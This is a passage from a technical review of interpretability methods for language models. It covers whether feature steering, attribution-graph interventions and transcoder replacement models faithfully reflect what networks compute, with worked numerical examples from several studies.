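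Grant and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, call this a hidden pathway, meaning a part of the network that is inactive on natural inputs but influences behaviour during an intervention. Researchers usually can't tell whether an intervention on an ordinary network succeeded through such a pathway, so Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, added hidden pathways to four language models with between 124 million and 7 billion parameters. They set the pathways' thresholds just above the highest value that occurred on any of their test prompts, so the models behaved as before on those prompts. They then switched the pathways off to see which successful interventions had depended on them.

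The interventions changed a singular verb to a plural one, for example, or "he" to "she". They did not use SAE features, but several also added a scaled direction to the residual stream. One method searches for the direction that best changes the answer. When the team ran this search on models with planted pathways, 81–100% of its successes on the pronoun task relied mainly on those pathways, for three of the four kinds of pathway. The team also tested directions found in the original models, at up to four times their natural strength. With the same three kinds of pathway, 39–63% of these directions' successes on this task in the two Pythia models relied mainly on planted pathways.

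Researchers sometimes choose features by how well they steer, as Arad and colleagues and Wang and colleagues do. Choosing the best steerers from thousands of features is partly a search for directions that change the output, even though the SAE itself doesn't search for them.

Small pushes reduce the risk but don't remove it. On the pronoun task, two common measures of how far an altered activation was from natural ones did worse than chance at finding the false successes. The altered activations tended to be closer to natural ones in false successes than in genuine successes, perhaps because a planted pathway could change the answer with only a small push.

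In networks that nobody had tampered with, Liu and Chen found that at most 0.8% of successful standard interventions relied heavily on neurons outside their normal range. This is only partly reassuring, because the test misses some kinds of false success. In a check on planted pathways, it caught 80–94% of false successes when the pathway pushed individual neurons out of range, but at most 2.6% when each neuron stayed within its range and only the combination was unusual. The 0.8% figure also comes from a few simple grammatical tasks, so it provides little evidence about steering features for bridges or deception at ten times their highest activity.

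### One translation feature out of 22

An earlier group found features in Gemma 2 that seemed to start translation. In *Recurrence Is Not Enough*, Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) tested whether such features do the same job when the languages change. To test whether the model uses the features, they both removed them and modestly amplified them.

The team looked for features in four settings, which combined different source languages, target languages and languages of instruction. A feature had to be active at a key position, such as just before the text to be translated, in over 60% of cases. Removing it also had to change the network's internal state in a consistent direction. This change had no minimum size, so a feature with a tiny but regular effect could pass. In Gemma 2, 22 features passed in all four settings.

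The team then tested these features on 862 examples not used in the search. They doubled or zeroed a feature's activity at the last token of the prompt. A feature that starts translation should improve the results when doubled and harm them when zeroed. They measured translation quality with COMET, an automatic score.

Only one of the 22 features clearly behaved this way. Doubling it raised COMET by 2.33 to 5.22 points in the four settings, from baselines in the 60s. Removing it lowered the score by about 4 to 6 points in three settings and by 0.49 in the fourth. When the team extended the test to 23 language combinations, doubling helped and removal hurt in every one. For English-to-Chinese translation with English instructions, doubling the feature cut the share of outputs that were not translations at all from 35.6% to 21.9%, and removing it raised the share to 52.9%.

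This is much stronger evidence than a single striking demonstration. The doses were close to natural, removing the feature tested whether the model normally relied on it, and 21 candidates that had passed the same selection served as a comparison. The direct path might still explain part of the effect, because amplified outputs in the examples begin with phrases such as "Translation:", and merely making this first word more likely could lead the model to translate.

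Nguyen and colleagues also found 22 recurring features in Gemma 3 and again single out one, but the contrast with the others is less sharp. Six other features also had the expected sign in all eight tests, though their effects were mostly smaller. Another feature made translations worse when doubled, and removing it lowered COMET by 10 to 20 points, far more than removing the chosen feature did. The network evidently depends on this feature, but the pattern doesn't fit a switch for translation. The count of one therefore depends on what the team was looking for, and it would be wrong to conclude that Gemma 3 doesn't use the other 21.

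If removing a feature has no effect, that doesn't prove the feature is unused either, because other features may compensate for its removal. The team tested features one at a time, so it could not have detected this.

### Random directions of the same size

Steering may change a model's behavior simply because it disturbs the activations by a large amount. Researchers can test for this by steering equally hard in a random direction. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026) ran this test on Qwen3-1.7B, Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B in *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*.

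They chose three features in Qwen, with labels about philosophy of mind, an AI's disclaimers about itself, and wonder. They steered against all three together while the model responded to six prompts, including requests for a tomato soup recipe and instructions for changing a tyre. Of the 72 answers, 7 kept the layout of a recipe but had meaningless codes in place of ingredients or amounts. They then tried 50 random directions, which changed the length and angle of the activation vectors by about the same amount, and found the pattern in only 6 of 2,400 answers.

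Five other sets of three features, matched for the size of the push, produced the codes in none of their 360 answers, so this specific kind of damage depended on which features were chosen. Several of these sets still damaged the text in other ways, so damage in general did not depend on that choice.

The evidence is weaker for the usual practice of steering one feature at a time. When the team pushed against only the philosophy feature, changing the activations by a similar amount, 1 of 90 answers contained the codes, too few to distinguish the feature from a random direction. The answers also lost about a third of their variety in vocabulary, as they did with random directions. The difference was clearer in Llama, where steering a single feature broke 3 of 24 answers to unrelated requests, while random directions broke none of 120.

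These comparisons measure damage, so they don't show that the labels are right. To test a label, researchers would count how often the behaviour it names appears when they steer along the feature's direction and when they steer along random directions.

Random directions are also an easy control to beat. In a space with 2,000 dimensions, a random direction of length 1 typically has a dot product of about 0.02 with any given direction of length 1, so steering along it barely changes the activation along any direction the network uses. If a feature does better than random directions, we can reject the idea that any push of that size would have worked, but many other directions the network uses might still have worked too. Other features with different labels, matched for size, are a harder control to beat.

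### Doses and side effects

Steering at a single strength can give the wrong impression of a feature. When Ronge and colleagues steered Llama with a tennis feature on the prompt "My favorite sport is", a coefficient of 1 changed the answer from baseball to soccer, and tennis appeared only at a coefficient of 2. A researcher who tried just one of these coefficients would have reached a different conclusion about the label depending on which one they chose.

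Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen found a more serious problem with the Qwen feature labelled as an AI's disclaimers about itself. The model normally gave such disclaimers in 87.5% of its answers to questions about its identity. Turning the feature down strongly reduced the rate to 3.1%, as expected from the label. But turning it up also reduced the rate, to 34.4% at a dose of 500 and to zero at 1,000. At 500 the model began to describe itself as deep in contemplation.

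Those doses were very large. The activation vectors for generated text had an average length of about 840, so a dose of 1,000 was larger than the average activation. At 500, only 12 of 96 answers were free of heavy repetition, compared with 89 of 96 without steering. The standard automatic check for broken text found no problems at that dose, because it detects repeated words and very short answers, not recycled phrases.

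A similar feature in Gemma gave a cleaner result. Turning it down reduced disclaimers from 97.2% to 61.1%, as its label suggested, but it also had an effect the label did not suggest: the model spoke as "we" in every answer, up from 5.6%. The text was as varied as usual. The team screened 50 Qwen features for similar shifts and found no other clear case, though most of Qwen's text was already repetitive at the doses needed to change it. How common such features are is unknown.

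Researchers can easily miss steering effects outside the label's subject unless they look for them. When Anthropic strengthened a feature for awareness of gender bias in its study of 29 features in Claude 3 Sonnet, the model's score for gender bias rose by 10% and its score for age bias rose by 13%. Strengthening a feature for opposition to abortion increased anti-immigration answers by 21.6%, while strengthening a feature about immigration increased them by only 3.9%. Anthropic concluded that the contexts in which a feature is active don't reliably predict the effects of steering it.

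The same study found a range of doses in which general knowledge scores barely fell. Ronge and colleagues object that a feature which does nothing would also leave those scores intact, so researchers have to measure the intended effect and the side effects at the same dose. Sprejer, Stanchi and colleagues (2026) found in *Mind the Performance Gap* that feature steering substantially reduced performance even when it controlled the intended behaviour. Nguyen and colleagues checked their Gemma 2 translation feature on summarising and recognising names, and saw only small changes. But the model already summarised so poorly, scoring between 0.007 and 0.131 out of 1, that the summarising test could hardly have revealed any harm.

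A feature's own direction may not be the best way to produce the feature's effect. Chalnev, Siu and Conmy (2024), in *Improving Steering Vectors by Targeting Sparse Autoencoder Features*, measured which features steering activates and used the measurements to construct directions that raise a chosen feature with fewer side effects. Overall, these directions balanced the intended effect against coherent text better than the features' decoder directions did.

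## What do interventions on an attribution graph test?

Steering tests features one at a time or in small sets. An attribution graph represents a larger claim, that one feature raises another, which raises a third, which makes a word more likely. Researchers test such a chain by changing an early feature and checking whether the later features and the output respond as the graph predicts. The first step will almost certainly match, because the graph and the test use the same arithmetic. The later steps depend on how the original network responds, so the prediction can fail there.

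### The local replacement model

An attribution graph describes a modified copy of the network that researchers build for a single prompt. Ameisen and colleagues make four changes to the original:

1. They replace the MLPs with transcoder features. This change alone leaves a large gap. In an 18-layer research model, the best replacement chose the same next token as the original on only 50% of test prompts. The team had left out the easiest prompts.
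2. They add back whatever the transcoders missed of each MLP's output on the prompt. These "error terms" are constants, one for each MLP at each token position.
3. They freeze attention. An attention layer works out how much each position should take from the others, then copies information across in those proportions. The team keeps the proportions from the original run, so only the copying remains, and copying is linear.
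4. They freeze normalisation. The network repeatedly divides its activation vectors by a measure of their size, and the team keeps the divisors from the original run.

The error terms restore every MLP's real output, so the local model matches the network exactly on its prompt, but only there. Suppose an MLP turns a number x into x², and a transcoder predicts 2x. On a prompt where x is 3, the MLP gives 9 and the transcoder gives 6, so the error term is 3. The local model then computes 2x + 3, which also gives 9. If a researcher changes x to 4, the MLP gives 16 but the local model gives 11. Ameisen and colleagues compare the local model to a Taylor approximation, a simple formula that matches a complicated one at a chosen point but becomes less accurate away from it. They use the term "mechanistic faithfulness" for how closely the local model and the network agree when researchers disturb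 them.

### Edges and error nodes

With attention and normalisation frozen, the only nonlinear step left is the threshold that each feature applies to its own input. The direct influence of a source feature s on a later target feature t is then a simple product:

edge(s → t) = a_s × (d_s · J e_t)

Here a_s is the source's activity on the prompt, d_s is its decoder direction and e_t is the target's encoder vector. The matrix J represents all the frozen linear paths from source to target, through the residual stream and the copying part of attention. A cross-layer feature has several decoder directions, so its edge is a sum over the layers it writes to before the target. If the source's activity is 3 and the term in brackets is 0.5, the edge is 1.5.

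The edges into a feature, plus any constant terms, sum exactly to its pre-activation. This is true by construction for any dictionary, even a random one.

The graph has nodes for the prompt's tokens, the active features, the possible output tokens and the error terms. Error nodes influence other nodes but have no incoming edges, so researchers cannot trace a path back beyond them. In one example, a model refused a malware request that had scrambled capitals and spelling. Almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so Ameisen and colleagues could not trace what had triggered the refusal.

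Two scores measure how much of a graph depends on errors. Both ignore the signs of the edges and scale each node's incoming edges to add up to 1. *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution* (2026) defines the replacement score as the share of paths from the prompt to the output that run entirely through features. It defines the completeness score as the share of each node's input that comes from features or tokens instead of errors, giving more weight to nodes with more influence on the output.

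Suppose an output token gets 70% of its input from a feature and 30% from an error node, and the feature gets 80% of its input from the prompt and 20% from an error node. The replacement score is 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56. The completeness score is less strict and lies between 0.7 and 0.8. On one real prompt, a cross-layer transcoder with 10 million features scored 0.61 for replacement and 0.80 for completeness, while separate transcoders for each layer scored 0.37 and 0.78.

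A dictionary can do badly on these scores, but they are computed entirely from the graph and measure the size of the error terms, not the accuracy of the other edges. A transcoder that reproduced every MLP output perfectly would score 1 on both, even if its features computed those outputs differently from the network.

### Where the interventions run

The graph describes the replacement model, but in its published case studies Anthropic perturbs the original network. The dictionary supplies both the directions of the perturbations and the encoders used to measure the response. The researchers also keep attention patterns fixed at their values from the unperturbed run, as the graph does.

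Cross-layer features complicate the procedure because one feature can write to many layers. Adding its decoder direction at each layer while the model runs could count its effect twice, since the network's own response at an early layer may already produce part of what the feature writes to a later one. Ameisen and colleagues avoid this with "constrained patching". They take the MLP outputs from the undisturbed run for a range of layers, such as 1 to 5, change the feature's contribution to those outputs, and hold the results fixed so that nothing inside the range can respond to the change. From layer 6 onwards, the original MLPs run normally and can respond.

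In the alternative, "iterative patching", the features inside the range recompute their activities after the change, and the researchers then put the resulting state back into the original network. This includes knock-on effects within the range, but the replacement model calculates them, so testing the graph's predictions for those layers would partly compare the replacement model with itself. Ameisen and colleagues prefer constrained patching for testing graphs, partly because errors build up with repeated encoding and decoding.

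Freezing attention can also hide mistakes in the graph. The team asked a model a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended, and it correctly chose B, 1945. The graph traced this answer to a feature active on tokens following "(b)", but left out how the model knew that 1945 was right, a step that ran through attention. If a feature works mainly by changing where the model attends, the graph has no edge for that effect, and an intervention with frozen attention will find no effect either. The test would then agree with the graph even though the feature does have an effect in the unaltered network.

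### Why the first step is nearly guaranteed

Suppose a graph contains the chain A → B → C → X, where A, B and C are features in successive layers and X is an output token. For simplicity, A affects C and X only through B, and B affects X only through C.

- A has an activity of 3, and its decoder direction has a dot product of 0.5 with B's encoder. The edge is 1.5. Other inputs give B another 0.5, so its activity is 2.
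- B's decoder direction has a dot product of 0.8 with C's encoder. The edge is 2 × 0.8 = 1.6. Other inputs give C another 0.4, so its activity is also 2.
- Each unit of C's activity adds 1 to the logit of X.

A researcher now removes A. According to the graph, B should fall by 1.5, to 0.5. C should then fall by 1.5 × 0.8 = 1.2, to 0.8, and the logit of X should also fall by 1.2.

In the original network, removing A means subtracting 3 times A's decoder direction from the residual stream. The researcher then reads B by taking the dot product of the result with B's encoder. Removing A lowers B by 3 × 0.5 = 1.5, as predicted, but this is the same calculation that produced the edge. If A's decoder and B's encoder were random vectors with a dot product of −0.02, the edge would be −0.06, and removing A would raise B by 0.06, again as predicted.

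C is different because the original network has an MLP instead of feature B, and removing A slightly changes the MLP's input. The transcoder was trained to imitate this MLP on ordinary text, where A's direction may always appear together with some other signal. If the MLP's neurons respond to that signal rather than to A's direction, removing A will not change their output, and C will not change either.

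| | Before | Graph's prediction without A | Network whose MLPs respond like the transcoders | Network whose MLPs ignore the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activity of A | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Activity of B | 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Activity of C | 2 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 2 |
| Change in the logit of X | none | −1.2 | −1.2 | 0 |

Only the last two rows can distinguish the networks. Ameisen and colleagues make the same point in an appendix. They describe direct interactions between features as "nearly forced" to be confirmed when attention is frozen, and as guaranteed when the intervention extends up to the target feature's layer. If it stops earlier, the MLPs in between can respond and may cancel the expected change. They write that the experiments instead test the knock-on effects the graph predicts.

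Removing feature A can change the output directly, without acting through downstream features. If A's decoder direction raises the logit of X, removing A lowers that logit, as in ordinary steering.

One of the team's case studies has both kinds of result. Given the title "The National Digital Analytics Group" followed by an opening bracket and the letter N, the model completes the acronym with "DAG". The graph contains features for the words, for saying each word's first letter, and for saying "DA" and "DAG". When the team suppressed the features for a word, the features for saying its initial also fell, which was nearly guaranteed. Suppressing the features for either "Digital" or "Analytics" also lowered the features for saying "DA". This is better evidence, at least for the part of the effect that passed through the initials.

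### How well graphs predict effects

In a more systematic test on 20 prompts, Ameisen and colleagues also removed each feature in the graph in turn and measured how much the features downstream changed. The Spearman correlation between these changes and the influence calculated from the graph was 0.72. Spearman correlation compares rankings, so the graph was fairly good at identifying which features would change most.

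The experiment's design probably produced part of that success. The team held the MLP outputs fixed from the removed feature's layer to two layers later, so features that read from the network within this range could show only the direct effect of the removal. The correlation combines these pairs of features with more distant pairs, for which the original MLPs could respond to the removal. It also ignores whether an effect was positive or negative, so a graph could rank the effects well and still get the direction of some of them wrong.

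A related result is harder to dismiss. The team measured how much removing each feature changed the model's output, and compared three predictors of that change: the feature's activity, its direct edge to the output, and its total influence along all paths. Total influence predicted the changes best. Including the longer paths should not have helped if they had nothing to do with the network.

The team then tested the local replacement model as a whole by applying the same disturbance to it and to the original network, and measuring how each model's activations changed. One layer later, the two changes had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular. The squared difference between the changes was about 40% of the squared size of the original network's change (a normalised squared error of about 0.4).

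These numbers are hard to interpret without a baseline. If the team compared vectors in the residual stream, as its description suggests, some agreement was certain, because the residual stream carries the disturbance forward in both models. Suppose the disturbance has length 1, and the original network responds by adding a vector of length 0.75 at right angles to it. A replacement model that did not respond at all would still have a cosine similarity of 1/√(1 + 0.75²) = 0.8 with the network, and a normalised error of 0.5625/1.5625 = 0.36. Both values are close to those the team reported. The replacement model may well have responded correctly in part, but to know how much its response contributed to the agreement, we would need to compare it with a copy whose features could not respond.

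Agreement became much worse over further layers. The direction of the change drifted gradually, but its size could be very wrong, especially with larger dictionaries. The team suspects that the frozen divisors cause the errors in size, because the original network can rescale a large disturbance and the local model can't. Transcoders trained separately for each layer had similar problems.

### Choices that favour success

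Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that this decay seems at odds with their case studies, in which interventions usually worked. One reason may be that the case studies are a less demanding test of the graph. They mostly check whether the activation of a group of features goes up or down, and three choices make a positive result more likely.

The team combines related features into "supernodes" and changes the features in each one together. This can be sensible, because a dictionary may divide one concept among many features. For example, the team wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during", and no single feature was active on all of them. But people form the groups by hand, sometimes using edges from the graph they are testing, and they generally want the features in a group to push later nodes in the same direction. A successful intervention then shows that a set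 of features, chosen partly for its predicted effect, has roughly that effect.

For each supernode, the team tries intervening over different ranges of layers and reports the range that most suppresses the output. Suppose an intervention had no systematic effect, and each of ten ranges was independently as likely to raise the output as to lower it. The chance that at least one range lowered it would be 1 − 1/2¹⁰, or 99.9%. Neighbouring ranges give similar results, so the real chance would be lower, but the best result will still tend to overstate the typical one. This problem affects the results for other supernodes less, because the team chose the range by its effect on the output.

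**Negative factors.** Setting a feature to zero often changed the output too little, so the team usually multiplied its activity by −1 or a more negative number. In the example above, multiplying by −1 would change A from 3 to −3, twice the change from setting it to zero. Suppressing the features for saying "A" in the middle of the acronym had only a minor effect at −1 but a clear one at −5. The team thinks the features capture only part of each mechanism, so the intervention has to overcompensate. That may be right, but a larger change could also be needed because the network makes little use of the feature's direction. Features in these dictionaries never have negative activity on ordinary text, so the test also puts the network in a state unlike those it is normally in.

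Some of the results would still have been hard to get by chance. Claude 3.5 Haiku correctly answers 36 + 59 with 95. The graph contained one path for the last digit of the sum and others for its approximate size. When the team suppressed the features for a number ending in 6, the features for the sum's last digit became less active, those for its size stayed mostly intact, and the model confidently answered 98. Only the last digit changed, as one would expect if the model computes it separately from the approximate size.

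If the model had added the remaining digit to itself, that would explain this answer, because 9 + 9 ends in 8, but it would not explain what happened when the features for a number ending in 9 were suppressed. The answer should then have been 92, but the model answered 91. The graph predicted which part of the answer would change, but not what it would change to.

### Graphs as hypotheses

The authors mainly defend graphs as a way of generating hypotheses. They test short claims from a graph, such as "A activates B, which makes X more likely", in the original network, and don't ask readers to accept the whole graph. They describe this testing as "very coarse" and say they can't guarantee that the replacement model has learned the network's mechanisms. They also suggest that their descriptions may be accurate only at a coarse level. They write that a graph would ideally predict how changing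 any feature at any layer affects any other feature.

It is reasonable to take hypotheses from an imperfect graph and test them by intervention. A graph contains thousands of possible explanations, and a method that finds a few good ones is useful even if the rest of the graph is wrong. It doesn't matter that the hypothesis came from the dictionary, as long as the experiment could have rejected it. That condition holds for the addition example and for effects several steps along a chain, but not for a first step, where almost no network could have contradicted the prediction.

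The number of hypotheses researchers tried also matters. If a team inspects many graphs and reports only those whose interventions worked, some of its successes may be luck. Mazur, Konovalova and Alanov (2026), in *DifFRACT*, took steps to avoid this when they traced circuits in FLUX.1, an image generator. They looked at about 2,000 features, built about 150 graphs, and kept a graph if it suggested a testable hypothesis, whether or not the intervention later succeeded. For ten experiments, annotators compared images made with and without the intervention, not knowing which was which, and chose from answers the team had fixed in advance.

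Their interventions run in a hybrid model, where a transcoder replaces the MLP that contains the chosen feature and the rest of the generator is unchanged, including later layers that the graph doesn't cover. The team judges the effect on the finished image, so the measurement doesn't depend on the dictionary. In one comparison, the team tried to overcome the generator's tendency to give certain objects a particular colour. Features chosen from the graph destroyed the object less often than the same number of features chosen because they were active at the same time. They also corrected the colour more often than the target feature did alone. This supports the graph's choice of features, but it doesn't test each edge between them.

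### What users of circuit-tracer test

Much of the work outside Anthropic uses *circuit-tracer*, an open-source library for building graphs and intervening on them (Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues, 2025). According to its paper, the library uses iterative patching by default and also offers constrained patching and "direct-effects" patching, the last of which blocks knock-on effects altogether.

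In one demonstration, Hanna and colleagues asked Gemma 2 2B for the capital of the state containing Dallas. The graph included features for Texas, which suggests that the model first identifies the state and then its capital. They used constrained patching on layers 16 to 21 to multiply the Texas features by −4 and set features for California to 10 times their activity on a similar prompt about Oakland. The most likely answer changed from Austin, at 44%, to Sacramento, at 30%.

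The researchers named a specific answer in advance, and the original network had to produce it. But the interventions were large, and the demonstration includes no comparison with other features. It also doesn't separate the California features' effect on the later layers from any direct boost they give to the word "Sacramento".

Birardi and Paulo (2026) ran a much larger version of this experiment in *Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting*, with all 2,450 ordered pairs of different US states. They did not freeze attention, because freezing it forces some direct effects. They grouped features by how they responded to a few related prompts, then suppressed the groups for one state and amplified those for another. The model switched to the intended capital for 72.8% of the pairs, compared with 0.7% when they intervened on random features matched for number and layer.

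The 72.8% is a best-case figure because, for each pair, the team tried seven combinations of groups and, if the usual strength failed, searched for a strength that worked. They ran a similar search for the random features, so the comparison is still fair. The method also transferred unevenly, succeeding for 77.8% of pairs in a test about book authors but only 18.9% in one about painters' first names.

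Birardi and Paulo also tried the features with the most influence in the graph, using enough of them to match the total influence of the labelled groups. These changed the answer for only 4.2% of the state pairs. A feature can have a lot of influence because it helps the model produce any capital city, so influence alone doesn't identify the features that determine which capital it produces.

The team's results also give a small test of the scores computed inside the graph. For the Dallas prompt, the automatic groups had a completeness of 0.83 and a replacement score of 0.53, compared with 0.70 and 0.30 for groups that people had made. But when the team used the groups to change the answers for the other 49 states to Austin, the automatic groups succeeded 40 times and the human-made groups 38 times. On this prompt, covering much more of the graph made little difference to control over the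 answer.

We learn more about whether a test can fail from a null result. In *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?*, Mao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) traced how Qwen-3 models handle three tasks in a chatbot's memory system: extracting facts from a conversation, deciding how to update the stored facts, and answering from them. They chose features using 70% of their examples and tested them on the rest. For each task, they removed the ten features that recurred most across graphs and measured how much the probability of the model's own top prediction changed. They compared this with the effect of removing random active features from the same layers.

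In the smallest model, with 0.6 billion parameters, the difference was 0.259 for updating, 0.004 for extracting facts and 0.012 for answering. The confidence intervals for the last two included zero, so the team reported no detectable effect for those tasks. The graphs contained recurring features for all three tasks, but the intervention supported their importance only for updating.

Amplifying the features gave erratic results. With the 4-billion-parameter model, the system normally recalled 83.8% of facts. Multiplying the activity of the features for extracting and answering by 5 cut recall to 21.8%, but multiplying it by 10 raised recall to 86.6%.

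The experiments on states and on memory mainly test whether a set of features matters to the output. They are weaker tests of whether the features influence one another in the order shown by the graph. *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph* (2025) uses graphs to predict whether each step of a model's reasoning is correct. It replaces the model's MLPs with transcoders, builds a graph for each step, and trains a classifier on the graph's structure. Whether a step is correct doesn't depend on the dictionary, so the classifier could easily fail. But if it succeeds, that shows only that the graphs contain information about errors, which could be true even if many of their edges were wrong.

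### Latent planning: conditions that a model can fail

In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Hanna and Ameisen (2026) ask whether Qwen-3 models plan ahead without writing the plan down. Their definition of planning can rule a mechanism out. An internal representation counts only if it causes the model both to produce a particular word or concept later (forward planning) and to write text that prepares for it (backward planning). Being able to read the future word from the model's activations is not enough.

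The simplest task is to complete sentences such as "Someone who handles financial records is". The correct continuation is "an accountant", so the model needs information about the noun before it can choose between "a" and "an". The largest model traced, with 14 billion parameters, usually chose correctly. In its graphs, features for the coming noun activated features for saying "a" or "an".

The team removed the noun features on examples that models got right, and multiplied their activity by 5 on examples that models got wrong. Where the correct article was "an", removing the features made it less likely and amplifying them made it much more likely. Where it was "a", the more common article, neither had much effect. Amplifying random features didn't help, although removing them sometimes did harm.

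These results could still come from a direct effect, because the decoder direction of an "accountant" feature might itself raise the probability of the token "an". The team therefore repeated the interventions while holding the model's other features fixed, which blocks any effect that passes through them. Removing the noun features now did less harm, and amplifying them made the correct article less likely about as often as more likely. Much of the original effect must therefore have passed through other features, which the graph suggested but the algebra does not guarantee.

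The second condition was much harder to meet in poetry. An earlier Anthropic study reported that Claude 3.5 Haiku plans a rhyme and then writes a line that leads up to it. Hanna and Ameisen gave Qwen-3 models the first lines of rhyming couplets. At the end of each line, they multiplied the features for its rhyme sound by −3 and added features for a different sound at 7 times their original activity. They found these strengths by trial and error. They checked the rhymes with a pronouncing dictionary, so the measure of success did not depend on the transcoders.

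The larger models switched to the new rhyme up to about 40% of the time, compared with a normal rhyming accuracy of about 60%. This supports forward planning. To test for backward planning, the team removed the last word from lines the models had written with and without the intervention, then steered the models to finish both kinds of line with the new rhyme. If a model had prepared for the new rhyme, the line it wrote under the intervention should have made that rhyme easier to reach. The models were about equally successful with both kinds of line, so the team concluded that the models did little backward planning in couplets.

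That negative result is limited because the rule for finding rhyme features missed a fair number of them, so the interventions may have left part of a planning mechanism untouched. The larger models also showed slight trends in the expected direction. In a further test with ordinary stories, the team steered models with features for particular words that the models were about to output. Some outputs built up to the word with phrases such as "in the night", and larger models did this more often. But only a few outputs were coherent, contained the word and adapted the preceding text to fit it.

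## Can a replacement model match the network and compute differently?

Two programs can sort the same list correctly by different steps. Similarly, a replacement model might produce a network's outputs by steps the network doesn't take. It would then be mechanistically unfaithful, and its attribution graphs would misdescribe how the network computes those outputs.

Olah (2025) argues in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness* that researchers took on this problem, without fully noticing, when they moved from SAEs to transcoders. A transcoder's features are used to describe how the MLP computes its output, and that description can be false even if the features are easy to understand and predict the output accurately on ordinary text. SAEs don't have this problem because their features aren't used to describe the computation, though they may be awkward for understanding it.

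The difference is likely to be small, because per-layer transcoders have to match every MLP's real output with a single layer of features, which leaves little room to compute it differently. Olah compares this to forcing two sorting programs to have the same memory contents after every operation, which would probably make them the same program. But the constraint doesn't fully determine the features. In a small language model whose MLP units were known, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026), in *Sparse Transformer*, got a transcoder's normalised error down to 0.01, yet its closest matches to the true output vectors had an average cosine similarity of only 0.709.

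### A memorised example

Olah's toy network takes a list of numbers and returns their absolute values, using two neurons for each number:

y_i = ReLU(x_i) + ReLU(−x_i)

If x_i is −0.5, the first neuron gives 0 and the second gives 0.5. The network handles each number separately. In the training data, each number is either 0 or a random value between −1 and 1. A transcoder trained on this data learns almost exactly the network's own neurons.

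Olah then left the network alone and changed the transcoder's training data. In 5% of the examples, the input was now the same point, p = (1, 1, 1, 0, 0, …). The network treats p like any other input, but the transcoder learned a feature for it, which adds the following to the output:

p × ReLU(λ p·x − b)

The feature measures how closely the input resembles p and then writes p. The transcoder's features for the first three numbers also changed so that they were inactive on p.

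A smaller version with invented weights shows what goes wrong. Its three inputs are never negative, so the correct output always equals the input. The memorisation feature has activity ReLU(x₁ + x₂ + x₃ − 2) and writes (1, 1, 1). The feature for x₁ has activity ReLU(x₁ − 0.6x₂ − 0.6x₃), and the features for x₂ and x₃ follow the same pattern.

| Input | Network's output | Active transcoder features | Transcoder's output |
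|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0, 0) | (1, 0, 0) | x₁ at 1 | (1, 0, 0) |
| (1, 1, 1) | (1, 1, 1) | Memorisation at 1 | (1, 1, 1) |
| (1, 1, 0) | (1, 1, 0) | x₁ and x₂ at 0.4 each | (0.4, 0.4, 0) |
| (1.1, 1, 1) | (1.1, 1, 1) | Memorisation at 1.1 | (1.1, 1.1, 1.1) |

The transcoder makes no errors on the first two inputs. If inputs like the last two are rare in the training data, its errors there hardly affect the loss. It uses one active feature for the repeated point instead of three. If the penalty is activity times the length of the decoder direction, it is √3, or about 1.7, for the memorisation feature and 3 for three separate features.

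This explains why, according to Olah, such features form only when the data contains a repeated point and the training rewards sparsity. When Olah varied both, the amount of memorisation depended on their product.

Language models memorise some passages, and a faithful transcoder should have features for them. But a researcher who finds a memorisation feature can't tell from the dictionary whether the network memorised the passage or only the transcoder did. Although Olah calls the note very preliminary and asks readers to have low confidence in it, it still shows that a transcoder can differ from the network within a single layer.

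### Matching responses to small changes

The last row of the table suggests that we can detect the problem by comparing how the two models' outputs respond to small changes in the input. Raising x₁ slightly from the repeated point raises only the first output in the network, but all three in the transcoder. The matrix of these sensitivities, with one entry for each pair of input and output, is called the Jacobian. At the repeated point, the network's Jacobian has ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere, while the transcoder's is all ones.

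Olah's proposed remedy, Jacobian matching, adds the squared difference between the two tables to the training loss:

‖J_MLP − J_transcoder‖²

In the example, six entries differ by 1, so the penalty is 6. Calculating whole Jacobians would take far too much computation for a real model. Olah instead picks a random direction and compares how the MLP and the transcoder respond to a small push along it, which gives the same penalty on average, up to a constant factor. In the toy network, this removed the memorisation feature, although the features for the first three numbers remained slightly inaccurate.

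Transcoders can partly avoid the penalty by learning features with large weights and very negative constants. These features are barely active, so they are penalized little, but they change the Jacobian a lot. Olah found that a sparsity penalty that levels off at high activity helps significantly.

A deeper problem is that superposition makes a perfect Jacobian match the wrong goal. Suppose a network spreads one feature over ten neurons that also help to represent other things. When that feature is active, the MLP should respond strongly to changes along one direction and weakly to changes along nine others. The weak responses are side effects of sharing neurons, so a good transcoder would leave them out.

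Jacobians can also measure faithfulness in real models. Lindsey, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse mixtures of linear transforms*, compared the Jacobians of transcoders with those of the original MLPs in an 18-layer language model. The similarity appeared to fall as the dictionaries grew. Part of the mismatch is unavoidable, because each active feature responds to changes along only one direction, so a transcoder with 50 active features can respond along at most 50 directions. The comparison also covers only very small changes. For larger changes, the evidence comes from Anthropic's perturbation tests, in which agreement decayed from layer to layer.

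The same team gives an example of how the computations might differ. Their transcoders represented addition with "lookup table" features, such as one for adding numbers ending in 6 and 9 to get a number ending in 5. Other research suggests that language models arrange numbers geometrically, so that one simple transformation can add many pairs. If so, the transcoder replaces the network's general rule with a list of separate cases. Lindsey and colleagues consider the list accurate in some sense but think it misses key structure. They propose replacing each MLP with a small set of linear transformations that switch on and off. In their preliminary tests, these transformations matched the Jacobian substantially better than transcoders did.

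### Two steps become one

Cross-layer transcoders (CLTs) weaken the protection that layer-by-layer matching provides against a replacement model that computes differently from the network. A first-layer CLT feature can write directly to the output of a later MLP, so it can predict the result of several steps from the first step's input.

Lange and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits*, built a small network by hand to find out whether this happens. It computes (a XOR b) AND (c XOR d), where XOR means that exactly one of two inputs is true. Each input is 1 for true or −1 for false. The first MLP has four neurons:

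e = ReLU(a − b − 1)

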